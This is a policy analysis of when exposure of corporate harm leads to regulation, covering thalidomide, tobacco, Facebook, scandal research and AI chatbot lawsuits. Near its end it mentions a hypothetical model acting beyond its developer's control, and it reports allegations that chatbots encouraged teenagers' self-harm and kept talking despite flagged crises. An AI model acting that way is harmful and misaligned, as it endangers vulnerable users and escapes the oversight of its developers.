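# Frontier AI and the conditions under which exposure leads to regulation

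## Four conditions behind regulation that followed exposure

Exposure-driven regulation means new binding rules, or new powers for a government agency, that follow the public revelation of harm or misconduct. American drug law is a standard example. Until 1938, a US company could sell a medicine without testing it. In October 1937, one manufacturer began selling a liquid anti-infective drug that used diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, as its solvent. The company had checked the drug's taste and colour but not its safety. Reports of deaths came in within days, and Congress began to seriously consider stalled bills to strengthen the drug law. It then passed the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to prove a drug safe before selling it. John Swann, historian at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tells this story in the FDA's *50th Anniversary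 of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*.

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. SB 53, a 2025 California law, defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Since 2024, employees, former employees and reporters have repeatedly tried to expose what goes on inside these companies. Whether the older pattern of exposure followed by regulation is repeating with frontier AI ("transfer" for short) depends a good deal on why exposure led to regulation in other industries.

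In the usual sequence, a product hurts people and somebody reveals it, perhaps a doctor or an employee with documents. Newspapers then report the story, an official body holds hearings or demands records, and a legislature passes a law. The steps can come in a different order, and the process can stop at any of them.

### What each condition does

Four conditions recur in the episodes that led to new laws. The first is identifiable victims, meaning particular people whose injuries can be traced to a company's product or conduct. Anger over their injuries gets legislators to act against an industry's wishes. Victims also make lawsuits possible, because courts generally require a plaintiff whom the defendant has hurt, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records.

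A damning document is an internal record showing that a company knew of a harm, or chose it, while saying otherwise in public. Such records matter because they shift the argument to whether the company lied. Without one, the company can claim that the injury was bad luck, and experts can dispute for decades whether the product is dangerous.

Standing authority is legal power that an agency holds before the scandal to investigate the industry and compel it to act. It gets the least attention of the four conditions but, judging by the cases below, may have the most influence on how long the process takes. An agency with this power can demand records or hold back a product as soon as trouble appears, and its staff know the industry well enough to help draft new regulation. If no agency has the power, the legislature must first create it, which gives the industry time to fight the bill and bargain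 over its wording.

A harm is graspable if a person without technical training can understand and picture it from a short account. This determines how far the story spreads, because a reporter must be able to tell it in a paragraph and a legislator must be able to repeat it to voters who have never thought about the subject.

Three episodes cannot prove that any of these conditions is necessary. Research on scandals and focusing events (sudden, harmful and widely known events that push an issue onto the political agenda) provides better evidence on that. But thalidomide, tobacco and Facebook are reasonable cases for comparison because they failed to meet different conditions, and law followed at very different speeds.

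### Thalidomide: law within three months of the front page

Thalidomide was a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1956. It seemed almost impossible to overdose on, and it appeared to help with morning sickness. Companies marketed it in more than 40 countries. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell it in the United States under the name Kevadon. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had joined the agency weeks earlier.

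According to Global Health NOW, the FDA could refuse a new drug over safety concerns but could do little else. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically if the agency did not act on it within 60 days. Kelsey thought Merrell's evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research and sent the application back before the deadline. Early in 1961 she learned from a report in a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves in the limbs. Kelsey, who had studied during the war how drugs cross the placenta, then asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, but her colleagues backed her.

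Late in 1961 a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia, working independently, traced clusters of a rare birth defect to thalidomide. In this defect, phocomelia, the long bones of the arms or legs are stunted or missing, so a child's hands may grow straight from the shoulders. The harm was unusually easy to grasp. Grünenthal withdrew the drug from the German market at once, and Merrell withdrew its application to sell it in the United States in March 1962.

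Even so, little happened in Washington for months. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins who had seen the injured children in Europe, briefed the FDA in April and then went to Congress. The New York Times and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but coverage then stopped until Senator Estes Kefauver, whose drug bill was in trouble, revived it. Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices, and had introduced the bill in 1961. It would, among other things, tighten the FDA's control over drug research. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of Kefauver's own party opposed it, and the White House had not supported it. According to the FDA's historian, Kefauver and his staff decided to leak the story of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post.

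The Washington Post put the thalidomide story on its front page in July 1962, and papers across the world followed. In August President Kennedy warned that the pills might still be in American medicine cabinets. Merrell had distributed them for what it described as an investigation to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. According to an FDA consumer bulletin, Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments on 10 October 1962, about three months after the front-page story.

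The missing condition was a damning document. In Swann's account, no leaked company record played an important part; the leak came from a senator's office and concerned a civil servant who had done her job. Most of the victims were also outside the United States. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), a history from the Washington public broadcaster, counts more than 2,500 injured babies in Germany and 17 in the United States. About ten of those 17 cases came from Merrell's so-called investigation, and in the rest the parents had brought the drug in from abroad. So Americans legislated largely in response to a near miss, though the drug had thousands of victims in other countries.

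The most important provision of the 1962 law required companies to show that a drug works, although thalidomide did work as a sedative and the existing safety rule had already kept it out of American pharmacies. The provisions that gave the FDA more oversight of clinical trials and required patients' informed consent were more relevant to thalidomide. The law also moved control of prescription drug advertising to the FDA, because witnesses had told Kefauver about misleading advertisements. The children's injuries built support for a bill that Kefauver's staff had drafted mostly for other reasons. The same thing had happened in 1938, and the two cases suggest that an existing bill may matter nearly as much as the four conditions do.

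### Tobacco: fifteen years from the leak to the law

Tobacco had more victims than any drug disaster, and the harm was clear after the Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress responded quickly with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which put warnings on packets. The Act also barred states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. This displacement of state law by federal law is called pre-emption. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, judge that the companies won in the long run, since the labels also gave them a defence when sick smokers sued.

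The damning documents came out thirty years later. In 1988 a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson hired Merrell Williams, a paralegal, to go through millions of pages of company papers and pick out those that could hurt the company in court. When the firm laid him off in 1992, he kept copies of thousands of pages. On 12 May 1994 a box of them reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, with "Mr Butts" as the return address. Cummings and Pollay, who recount this history in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*, call what Glantz's team found in the papers undeniable evidence that the companies had recognised early on that cigarettes were addictive and harmful.

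One of the resulting articles, *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), traced 22 years of work on the pharmacology of nicotine, from 1962 to 1984, by employees of Brown & Williamson and its parent company. In January 1954, the manufacturers had placed an advertisement in 448 newspapers that questioned the link between smoking and cancer and promised that their cigarettes were safe. Such a gap between private research and public claims makes a document damning. Philip Hilts had already reported on some of the same papers in the New York Times, and Glantz put the box in the university library, which, according to PBS, was key to stopping the company from blocking public access.

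Up to this point the tobacco case was stronger than thalidomide had been. President Clinton later said that the published summaries had influenced his decision to regulate nicotine as a drug, and in 1996 the FDA issued rules restricting the sale and advertising of tobacco, especially to minors. The industry sued, and on 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court struck the rules down by five votes to four. Nobody on the Court disputed the danger. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that tobacco use posed "perhaps the single most significant threat to public health in the United States" (Education Week, 2000), but held that Congress had plainly not given the FDA the power it was claiming.

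The Court's reasoning shows that a scandal can do little when an agency lacks authority. LSU Law's *Supreme Court rules that the FDA has no authority to regulate tobacco* explains that both sides of the Court accepted that the plain words of the 1938 Act seemed to cover nicotine. But the FDA had denied for nearly 50 years that it had jurisdiction over tobacco, and Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on that understanding. The Act also required drugs to be safe and effective, so an agency that applied it honestly to cigarettes would have had to ban them, which the majority did not believe Congress could have wanted.

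In 1960 the FDA could hold up a sedative on the judgement of one medical officer, but forty years later it could not regulate cigarettes, even with thousands of pages of evidence. In the meantime, courts and state governments acted against the tobacco companies. Minnesota's attorney general sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, and the settlement released roughly 33 million more pages. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies had violated the racketeering law. Congress passed a bill giving the FDA authority over tobacco only on 12 June 2009, 15 years after the box of documents arrived and 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. President Obama signed it ten days later.

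The eventual law was a bargain with Philip Morris, the biggest company in the industry. It revived the 1996 rules, required graphic warnings and lifted the federal ban on state advertising rules. It also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing nicotine to zero, stopped states from setting their own product standards, and gave manufacturers and growers three non-voting seats on the scientific advisory committee. Glantz, the professor who had received the box, and his colleagues worried that the companies would use the phrase "FDA regulated" to repair their reputation. Most public health groups disagreed and supported the law.

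The missing authority does not explain all of the delay. Tobacco was a rich industry with lobbyists in every state, and growers had allies in Congress. But drug makers also opposed Kefauver hard, and they lost in a summer. The clearest evidence that the missing authority mattered is the 2000 ruling, which struck down rules solely for lack of authority, though Congress adopted much the same terms nine years later.

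### Facebook: documents without a regulator

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published a series of articles based on Facebook's internal communications. They showed, among other things, that the company knew Instagram, which it owns, could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, particularly among girls. The source was Frances Haugen, a product manager who had copied the documents before leaving. Facebook replied that the articles were inaccurate and that it cared about its effect on users, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Whistleblower turns up the heat on Facebook and Instagram*. On 5 October Haugen told a Senate subcommittee that the company's products "harm children, stoke division, and weaken our democracy" (Haugen 2021, *Opening Statement to Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation*).

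Three conditions were in place. The documents were about as good as such documents get, and parents could picture the harm. Individual victims took a little longer to become visible, but by February 2026 an installation in Los Angeles was displaying the faces of 50 children who had died because of online harm. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) used the installation to illustrate its report on Congress.

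Standing authority was missing, because no federal agency had the job of overseeing how an app treats a thirteen-year-old. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) records that Haugen filed her formal complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell their investors and has no say over how apps treat children. Haugen asked Congress for a dedicated regulator, which might employ former tech workers. Her reason, as Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters, was roughly that the only people trained to understand what was happening inside Facebook had "grown up" in companies like it. This was the drafting problem again, since Congress had nobody on the public payroll to turn to who knew the industry as the FDA's staff knew drugs.

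Nearly five years later, Congress was still debating children's online safety. In June 2026 the House passed a package on the issue by 267 votes to 117. It left out a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps against harm to minors. Senators regard this duty as essential, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, expected a clash over it. On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill from Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired Haugen's hearing. The two chambers would still have to settle their differences, as Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

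The European Union and Britain went further. The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, a year after Haugen's testimony. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose, including risks to minors, and lets the European Commission fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023 and gave enforcement to Ofcom, the existing communications regulator. Neither law can be credited to the leak, because the Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, before anyone outside Facebook had seen the documents, and the British plans were older still. Haugen's evidence reached legislators who already had a draft law, as Kefauver had in 1962.

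In the United States, the consequences came from the states, which used consumer protection laws that predate Instagram. A bipartisan group of attorneys general investigated after the newspaper reports, and 29 states sued the company, now called Meta, in 2023. The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026. About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). That is about one month of the company's 2025 revenue. The other terms may matter more than the money: a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on visible "like" counts.

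It seems better to count the settlement as enforcement of old law than as new regulation. Its terms bind Meta and resemble what a regulator might have written, but they do not bind TikTok or Snapchat, which Meta can only urge to follow, and no agency gained any power from them. The 2021 disclosures had produced no federal statute by August 2026, but the settlement is still a substantial result that a review of Congress alone would miss.

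### Two kinds of harm from frontier AI

Frontier developers can cause two quite different kinds of harm. The first is injury to users and other people directly affected by a product, such as a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm. This closely resembles the Instagram case, and Congress has treated it that way. The measures that the Senate committee approved in August 2026 also deal with AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The second is catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or very large damage caused by a frontier model. For example, someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon, or a model might act on its own in ways its developer cannot stop. Most laws written specifically for frontier developers, including SB 53, address this catastrophic risk.

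User injury meets the four conditions much more readily than catastrophic risk does. An injured user is an identifiable person with a family, and the company may well hold records of that person's exchanges with its product. Catastrophic risk has no identifiable victims until a catastrophe happens, when it is too late for a law to prevent it. Damning documents about such risks are also harder to find. An engineer's memo about a future danger is weaker evidence than one reporting an injury, because the company can answer that people disagree about the future. Thalidomide offers some encouragement, since it shows that a country can legislate after being mostly spared, although Kennedy could point to children already harmed in Germany.

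The test for each episode of exposure in frontier AI is therefore which of the four conditions were present, what binding rule followed, and which harm that rule addresses. A company's promise to behave better does not count as a binding rule, and neither does a bill that has passed only one chamber. The harm matters because anger over one problem can help pass a law about another. Kefauver's bill passed because of birth defects, though most of it dealt with other matters. Anger over injured users could similarly help pass a law on catastrophic risk. It could also produce a good child-safety law that does nothing about catastrophic risk, and it would be a mistake to count that law as transfer for both kinds of harm.

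## What research shows about scandals and new rules

Famous cases such as thalidomide, tobacco and Facebook may be unusual. Researchers have also studied the link between scandals and regulations more systematically, by counting both over long periods and by testing how news of a scandal changes what voters want. Much of this work builds on the idea of a focusing event.

### From disasters to scandals

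The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He argued that problems, policy proposals and political moods develop largely independently of one another, and that a new law becomes possible when somebody brings all three together. Bad statistics can create such an opening, but often a problem needs a focusing event as well. This could be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine.

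Birkland (2019) objects in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that only a crisis or disaster is really an event, since symbols and personal experiences have no definite time and place. In the late 1990s he had proposed a stricter definition, quoted in full in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal possible future harm, and the harm must be concentrated in a particular area or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called events that meet these criteria "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will attract.

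Attention does not guarantee a law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also dominate the news, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom change policy. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, and the industry was willing to discuss it before Congress. Birkland recounts that its representatives presented the accident as a success because the backup systems had worked. A developer could defend itself the same way after a near miss with a frontier model, which matters for the debate over AI "warning shots".

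Kingdon also thought that a focusing event leads to new policy only when something else accompanies it, usually an idea already in circulation. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, but conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. Kefauver's drug bill fits this description too.

Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, broaden Birkland's definition of a focusing event to include corporate scandals. They drop the requirements that the harm be concentrated and that elites and the public learn of it at the same time. They point out that the 2008 crisis was a focusing event for financial regulation even though Goldman Sachs knew the market was falling well before the public did. The broader definition seems necessary for studying exposure, because a damning document is by definition evidence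 that a company knew something the public did not. But it is also vaguer, which makes it easier to pick out focusing events in hindsight by looking at which events led to laws.

Some researchers define a scandal as a transgression that someone reveals and the media then cover intensively and with disapproval. By this definition, a disclosure that the press drops after two days is not a scandal, however serious its content.

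### Two centuries of accounting scandals

The longest statistical record concerns financial misconduct. In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017) compiled a history of scandals and rules in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. They searched the archives of leading newspapers, read the historical literature and asked local experts to check the results. An episode counted as an accounting scandal if it involved a company's financial reporting, was legally or morally wrong, hurt outsiders such as shareholders, and caused a public outcry. At least two members of the team classified each case independently. A wider category included bribery, insider trading, investment swindles and similar conduct. They also counted laws, standards and written conventions on financial reporting, plus broader rules that protect investors, and dated each one by the year it was enacted.

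They found 2,244 scandals, including 888 accounting scandals in the narrow sense, and 1,081 new rules. The 26 countries together averaged 4.2 scandals and 2.4 new rules a year from 1800 to 1969, and 33.1 scandals and 14.7 new rules a year from 1970 to 2015. Some of the increase is probably because newspaper archives improved and fewer countries have early records, though capital markets also grew enormously.

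Two series that both rise over time will look related whether or not one causes the other. The researchers therefore used a lead-lag method, which economists call a Granger causality test. For each country and year, they used the country's record of rules and scandals over the previous three years to try to predict whether a new rule would appear. If past scandals improve the prediction after allowing for past rules, scandals lead rules. They ran the same test in the other direction to see whether rules lead scandals. The main version also allowed for national income, inflation and lasting differences between countries.

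Scandals and new rules each helped to forecast the other. The table gives the size of the effects that Hail and colleagues estimated, comparing a country that had a scandal, or a new rule, in each of the previous three years with one that had none.

| Change in the previous three years | Chance of a scandal this year | Chance of a new rule this year |
|---|---|---|
| From no scandals to a scandal every year | 16% to 52% | 16% to 22% |
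| From no new rules to a new rule every year | 21% to 35% | 15% to 31% |

Three straight years of scandal raised the chance of a new rule by only six percentage points. A recent history of making rules was a better predictor.

The result is also less reliable for cases that matter for American AI policy. The link from scandals to rules was absent before 1945, appeared in the postwar data as a whole, and disappeared when the researchers looked only at the years after 1970. It was clear in emerging markets but not in developed ones. It was weaker still for accounting scandals and accounting rules alone. The recent results may be weak partly because scandals had become too common for the test to work well. After 1970, Japan had only eight years without a scandal and Britain only six.

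If new rules prevented misconduct, scandals should become rarer after them, but Finland was the only country where the relationship was negative, and it was not statistically significant there. Hail, summarising the work for the European Corporate Governance Institute, writes that the results cast doubt on how well regulation serves the public. Companies may move their misconduct to areas the new rule does not cover, or governments may fail to enforce the rule.

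A more favourable explanation is that more scandals follow a new law because it gives investigators something to enforce. Bribing foreign officials was treated as a cost of doing business until 1977, when the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and made it corporate fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought eight cases under the act in the first ten years and more than 50 in the first twenty. The data cannot separate these explanations or show how much misconduct there would have been without the rules. They also cover only financial wrongdoing, so they reveal little about whether drug laws prevent injuries or whether AI laws would. But they are a reason to judge a law's success separately from its passage, and even a clear case of transfer would not show whether frontier AI had become any safer.

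### What a scandal does to public opinion

Scandals may plausibly lead to new rules by changing voters' views, a mechanism that counting scandals and rules cannot reveal. Culpepper and colleagues tested whether a scandal changes voters' views with an experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In March 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed representative samples about their politics and their views on regulating technology companies. Ten days later it invited the same people to a second survey, in which the researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of two articles. One article covered the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used a Facebook app to obtain private information on as many as 87 million users. The other was a neutral piece about a retailer, which was Office Depot in the American version. A total of 3,986 people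 completed both surveys.

The researchers measured support for regulation on a five-point scale built from four statements. One was that technology companies should be regulated more, even if that meant fewer inventions like the iPhone. Reading about the scandal raised support in all four countries, by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. The American result surprised the researchers, who had expected no effect in the country where the largest technology companies are based. Reading about the scandal had a larger effect on salience, meaning how important people said the issue was to them personally. Salience rose by an average of 0.44 points on a similar scale, and by 0.55 in France and the United States.

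These shifts were moderate but enough to change the balance of opinion. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 per cent in the first survey to 50 per cent in the second. Among progressives it rose from 53 to 63 per cent. The reactions of left and right did not differ significantly in any of the countries.

Anger appears to explain much of this. The scandal article raised anger by 1.58 points, and each extra point of anger went with about 0.14 points more support for regulation, which implies an effect of roughly 0.23 points. The researchers calculate that anger accounted for more than 99 per cent of the total effect on support, salience and willingness to take political action. That figure looks doubtful, because the same multiplication for salience gives about 0.31, well below the 0.44 they measured directly.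 The percentage probably depends on how they built the model. They also assigned the articles at random but not the anger, so something else in the article may have changed both anger and opinion. People who already resented technology companies moved by 0.13 points, compared with 0.32 for less angry people, which is evidence against the rival explanation that scandals merely stir up existing resentment.

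Earlier research on banks had similar results. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee ran comparable experiments with 27,673 people in six countries. In the pooled data, every type of scandal story they tested raised support for financial regulation. When they repeated the experiments with different scandals, the results matched in four of the six countries.

These findings all concern what people tell pollsters. In the Facebook case, people responded just after reading an article they hadn't chosen. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which may itself have annoyed readers. Public opinion also doesn't necessarily lead to legislation, as the fate of Haugen's disclosures in Congress shows.

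### The successes and the failures

The passage of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform that followed the 2008 crash, shows how a scandal can help a stalled bill become law. In April 2010 Senate Republicans were blocking the bill. Senator Carl Levin chaired a subcommittee with the power to subpoena companies, and Goldman Sachs had given it about two million emails, apparently expecting that nobody would read them. Levin's staff read them and found employees using the phrase "shitty deal" about an investment the bank was selling to its clients. On 27 April Levin questioned Goldman executives for 11 hours. According to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of Culpepper and Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*, the Republican filibuster collapsed almost overnight. Opposing the bill now looked like defending Goldman Sachs, although nobody in Congress had changed their mind about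 the bill itself.

A scandal also helped save the European Union's data protection law. In June 2013, more than 3,000 amendments, many of them from Silicon Valley companies, were threatening to defeat the bill when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how American intelligence agencies were obtaining people's data from technology firms. The following March, the European Parliament passed the law with ten votes against. The United States had no comparable bill ready. Culpepper told Grossmann in the interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026) that by the time the Obama administration produced a privacy proposal, consultation with the industry had weakened it so much that neither privacy advocates nor technology companies wanted it.

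Such stories are persuasive, but people retell them because they ended in law, so anyone who studies only these cases will conclude that scandals lead to law. Lee conceded to Grossmann that the average effect across all corporate scandals might be small. The rise from 16 to 22 per cent in the accounting data is consistent with that, and even those data leave out misconduct that never reached a newspaper. Prospect adds that the book's most compelling examples are at least ten years old and raises the possibility that the pattern has already ended, now that audiences are so divided. That may be too gloomy, since California passed a strong privacy law in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica revelations. There, too, a proposal already existed, because a property developer named Alastair Mactaggart had been organising a ballot measure on privacy.

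Climate change is the clearest example of a scandal that did not lead to new rules. In 2015 Inside Climate News reported that Exxon's own scientists had built good models of global warming in the late 1970s, but that the company later stressed in public that the science was uncertain. The reporting was as damning as the tobacco papers, yet it had no visible effect on American climate policy. When Culpepper and Lee showed people coverage of the scandal years later, support for climate regulation rose among British, French and German readers and American Democrats, but not among American Republicans.

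Culpepper and Lee explain this by distinguishing "hard" issues from "easy" ones. An issue is hard if most voters have no settled view and know that they have none, as with bank regulation in 2010. It is easy if they react instinctively, usually along party lines. New information can change minds on a hard issue but does little to change them on an easy one.

Democrats and Republicans drew different lessons from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022 with liabilities of up to $8 billion. The scandal had seemed likely to build support for regulation, since more than 70 per cent of Americans said they knew little about cryptocurrency. Large majorities in both parties thought that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was guilty, but he was also one of the biggest donors to the Democrats. In the survey that Prospect cites, 31 per cent of Democrats blamed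 a lack of regulation, compared with 14 per cent of Republicans, who more often blamed the personal failings of the people in charge.

Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, in *Media effects revisited*, trace part of this divide to the news each side received. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about regulation, and right-leaning outlets wrote more about morality. Among people who followed the story in their usual media, awareness of the scandal was associated with more support for crypto regulation among Democrats and less among Republicans. The researchers then gave a new sample an article that carried no logo and included both explanations. Republicans' support rose by 0.23 points on a five-point scale, while Democrats' support, which had started higher, did not change. Party loyalty alone cannot explain the failure, since Republicans responded to an account that included the case for regulation.

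After accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and then at the telecoms firm WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which tightened corporate governance rules. The Republican majority in the House had opposed it only weeks earlier. Nothing comparable happened after the collapse of FTX. In March 2024, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will Crypto Regulation Become a Partisan Issue?* still saw no clear mandate on crypto from Congress or the public. A major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, did follow in July 2025, but as part of what the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Move Fast and Break Everything* describes as the industry's triumphant return.

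Partisanship is one reason for the difference, but existing law may be another. Some of Enron's most notorious accounting had stayed within the rules, so the rules looked inadequate. Bankman-Fried committed ordinary fraud, and prosecutors could convict him under laws already in place. A scandal may be more likely to lead to new regulation when it reveals harmful conduct that is legal.

The Facebook experiment is moderately encouraging for frontier AI, because in 2023 people on the left and right reacted alike to a technology scandal. But the researchers warn that a scandal can become partisan when it involves a politically active chief executive. They also note that the heads of the largest technology companies were prominent at President Trump's second inauguration, almost two years after the survey.

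### Evidence on the four conditions

None of these studies isolates one of the four conditions and measures its effect on legislation. The closest to a direct test is a set of experiments by Lee's team on identifiable victims. Lee told Grossmann that he had expected stories about particular families to move opinion much more than a plain account of what a company had done, but they mostly made little difference. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which affected 87 million users, also made people angry without an obvious individual victim. Identifiable victims may therefore matter less for winning over the public than campaigners assume. They could still matter a great deal in court or to legislators, which the experiments did not test.

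The evidence on damning documents comes from contrasting cases. The Goldman emails helped to pass a law within three months, while the Exxon papers changed almost nothing in the United States. Evidently, a damning document is not enough to bring about new rules once voters have taken sides. The experiments do not show how much difference the document itself makes, because the researchers did not compare a company that knew of a harm with one that did not.

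A harm that is easy to grasp fits the theory well, because Culpepper and colleagues argue that a scandal works by reducing a complicated policy question to a simple moral story. But their participants read a clear article about an event that had already happened. The study doesn't show whether people would react as strongly to a warning about a future catastrophe, and that question is important for most frontier AI law.

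Standing authority has the least supporting evidence of all the conditions. Hail and colleagues recorded when rules appeared but did not compare countries by the powers their regulators already had. Levin's subpoena is suggestive, but it came from a Senate subcommittee, not an agency. The FTX case may also complicate the argument, because a government with strong existing powers can punish the offender without changing the rules, much as the states did with Meta. The evidence for standing authority still comes mainly from the history of drugs and tobacco.

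## Chatbot deaths and sexualised images: AI harms that did lead to rules

Two kinds of harm from AI products have already led to binding rules. Several teenagers died by suicide after months of conversation with chatbots, and around the turn of 2026 people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make real women and children appear undressed in photographs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which were each involved in one or both episodes, also train large general-purpose models. The episodes are a closer comparison for frontier AI than tobacco or thalidomide because the same companies faced many of the same legislators in the same years.

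### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024. He had been talking to a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, which had rehired the startup's founders earlier that year. ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* summarises her central claim that the chatbot had enticed her son into sexualised conversations and prompted him to kill himself.

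Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. Google and Character Technologies settled it in January 2026, along with similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Dawn reported that they did not disclose the terms. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. A settlement spares a family a trial, but it also means that no jury decides whether the chatbot caused the death and that the company's records do not come out at trial.

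Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, including wrongful death and negligence. Two rest on strict product liability, which requires the family to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that OpenAI was careless. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

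At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the Raine case and other lawsuits against OpenAI to be coordinated so that the parties could deal with shared evidence and legal questions together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 lawsuits in total, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. All of them concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the families. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the group filed four more suits in October 2026 and expected them to join the proceeding.

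### Chat logs and the problem of causation

Unlike smokers' families, who had no record of what each cigarette did, the Raines had a transcript of their son's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had its own copy, along with the scores its software had given his messages. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, written by a consultant to the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports from these records that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Raine did, and that the number of his messages OpenAI's system flagged for self-harm rose tenfold.

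OpenAI based its defence on the same logs. It told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that his death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also argued that Raine had misused the product and broken its terms of service.

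The causation argument is serious. The family must show that a defect in ChatGPT contributed substantially to the death, and appalling messages do not prove that by themselves. Some teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts die without ever using a chatbot, and nobody can know what would have happened to Raine without one. But the referrals also help the plaintiffs, because they suggest that the software detected a crisis more than 100 times and still continued the conversation. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family's lawyers also point out that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

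A transcript records what a product did to one person but not what the company knew, so it is not quite a damning document. The self-harm flags come closer, because they are OpenAI's own record, made at the time, that something was wrong. It is an open question whether an automatic score that no employee may have read counts as the company "knowing" anything. The answer will matter well beyond suicide cases. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence becomes harder to make as a company's software gets better at detecting dangerous conversations.

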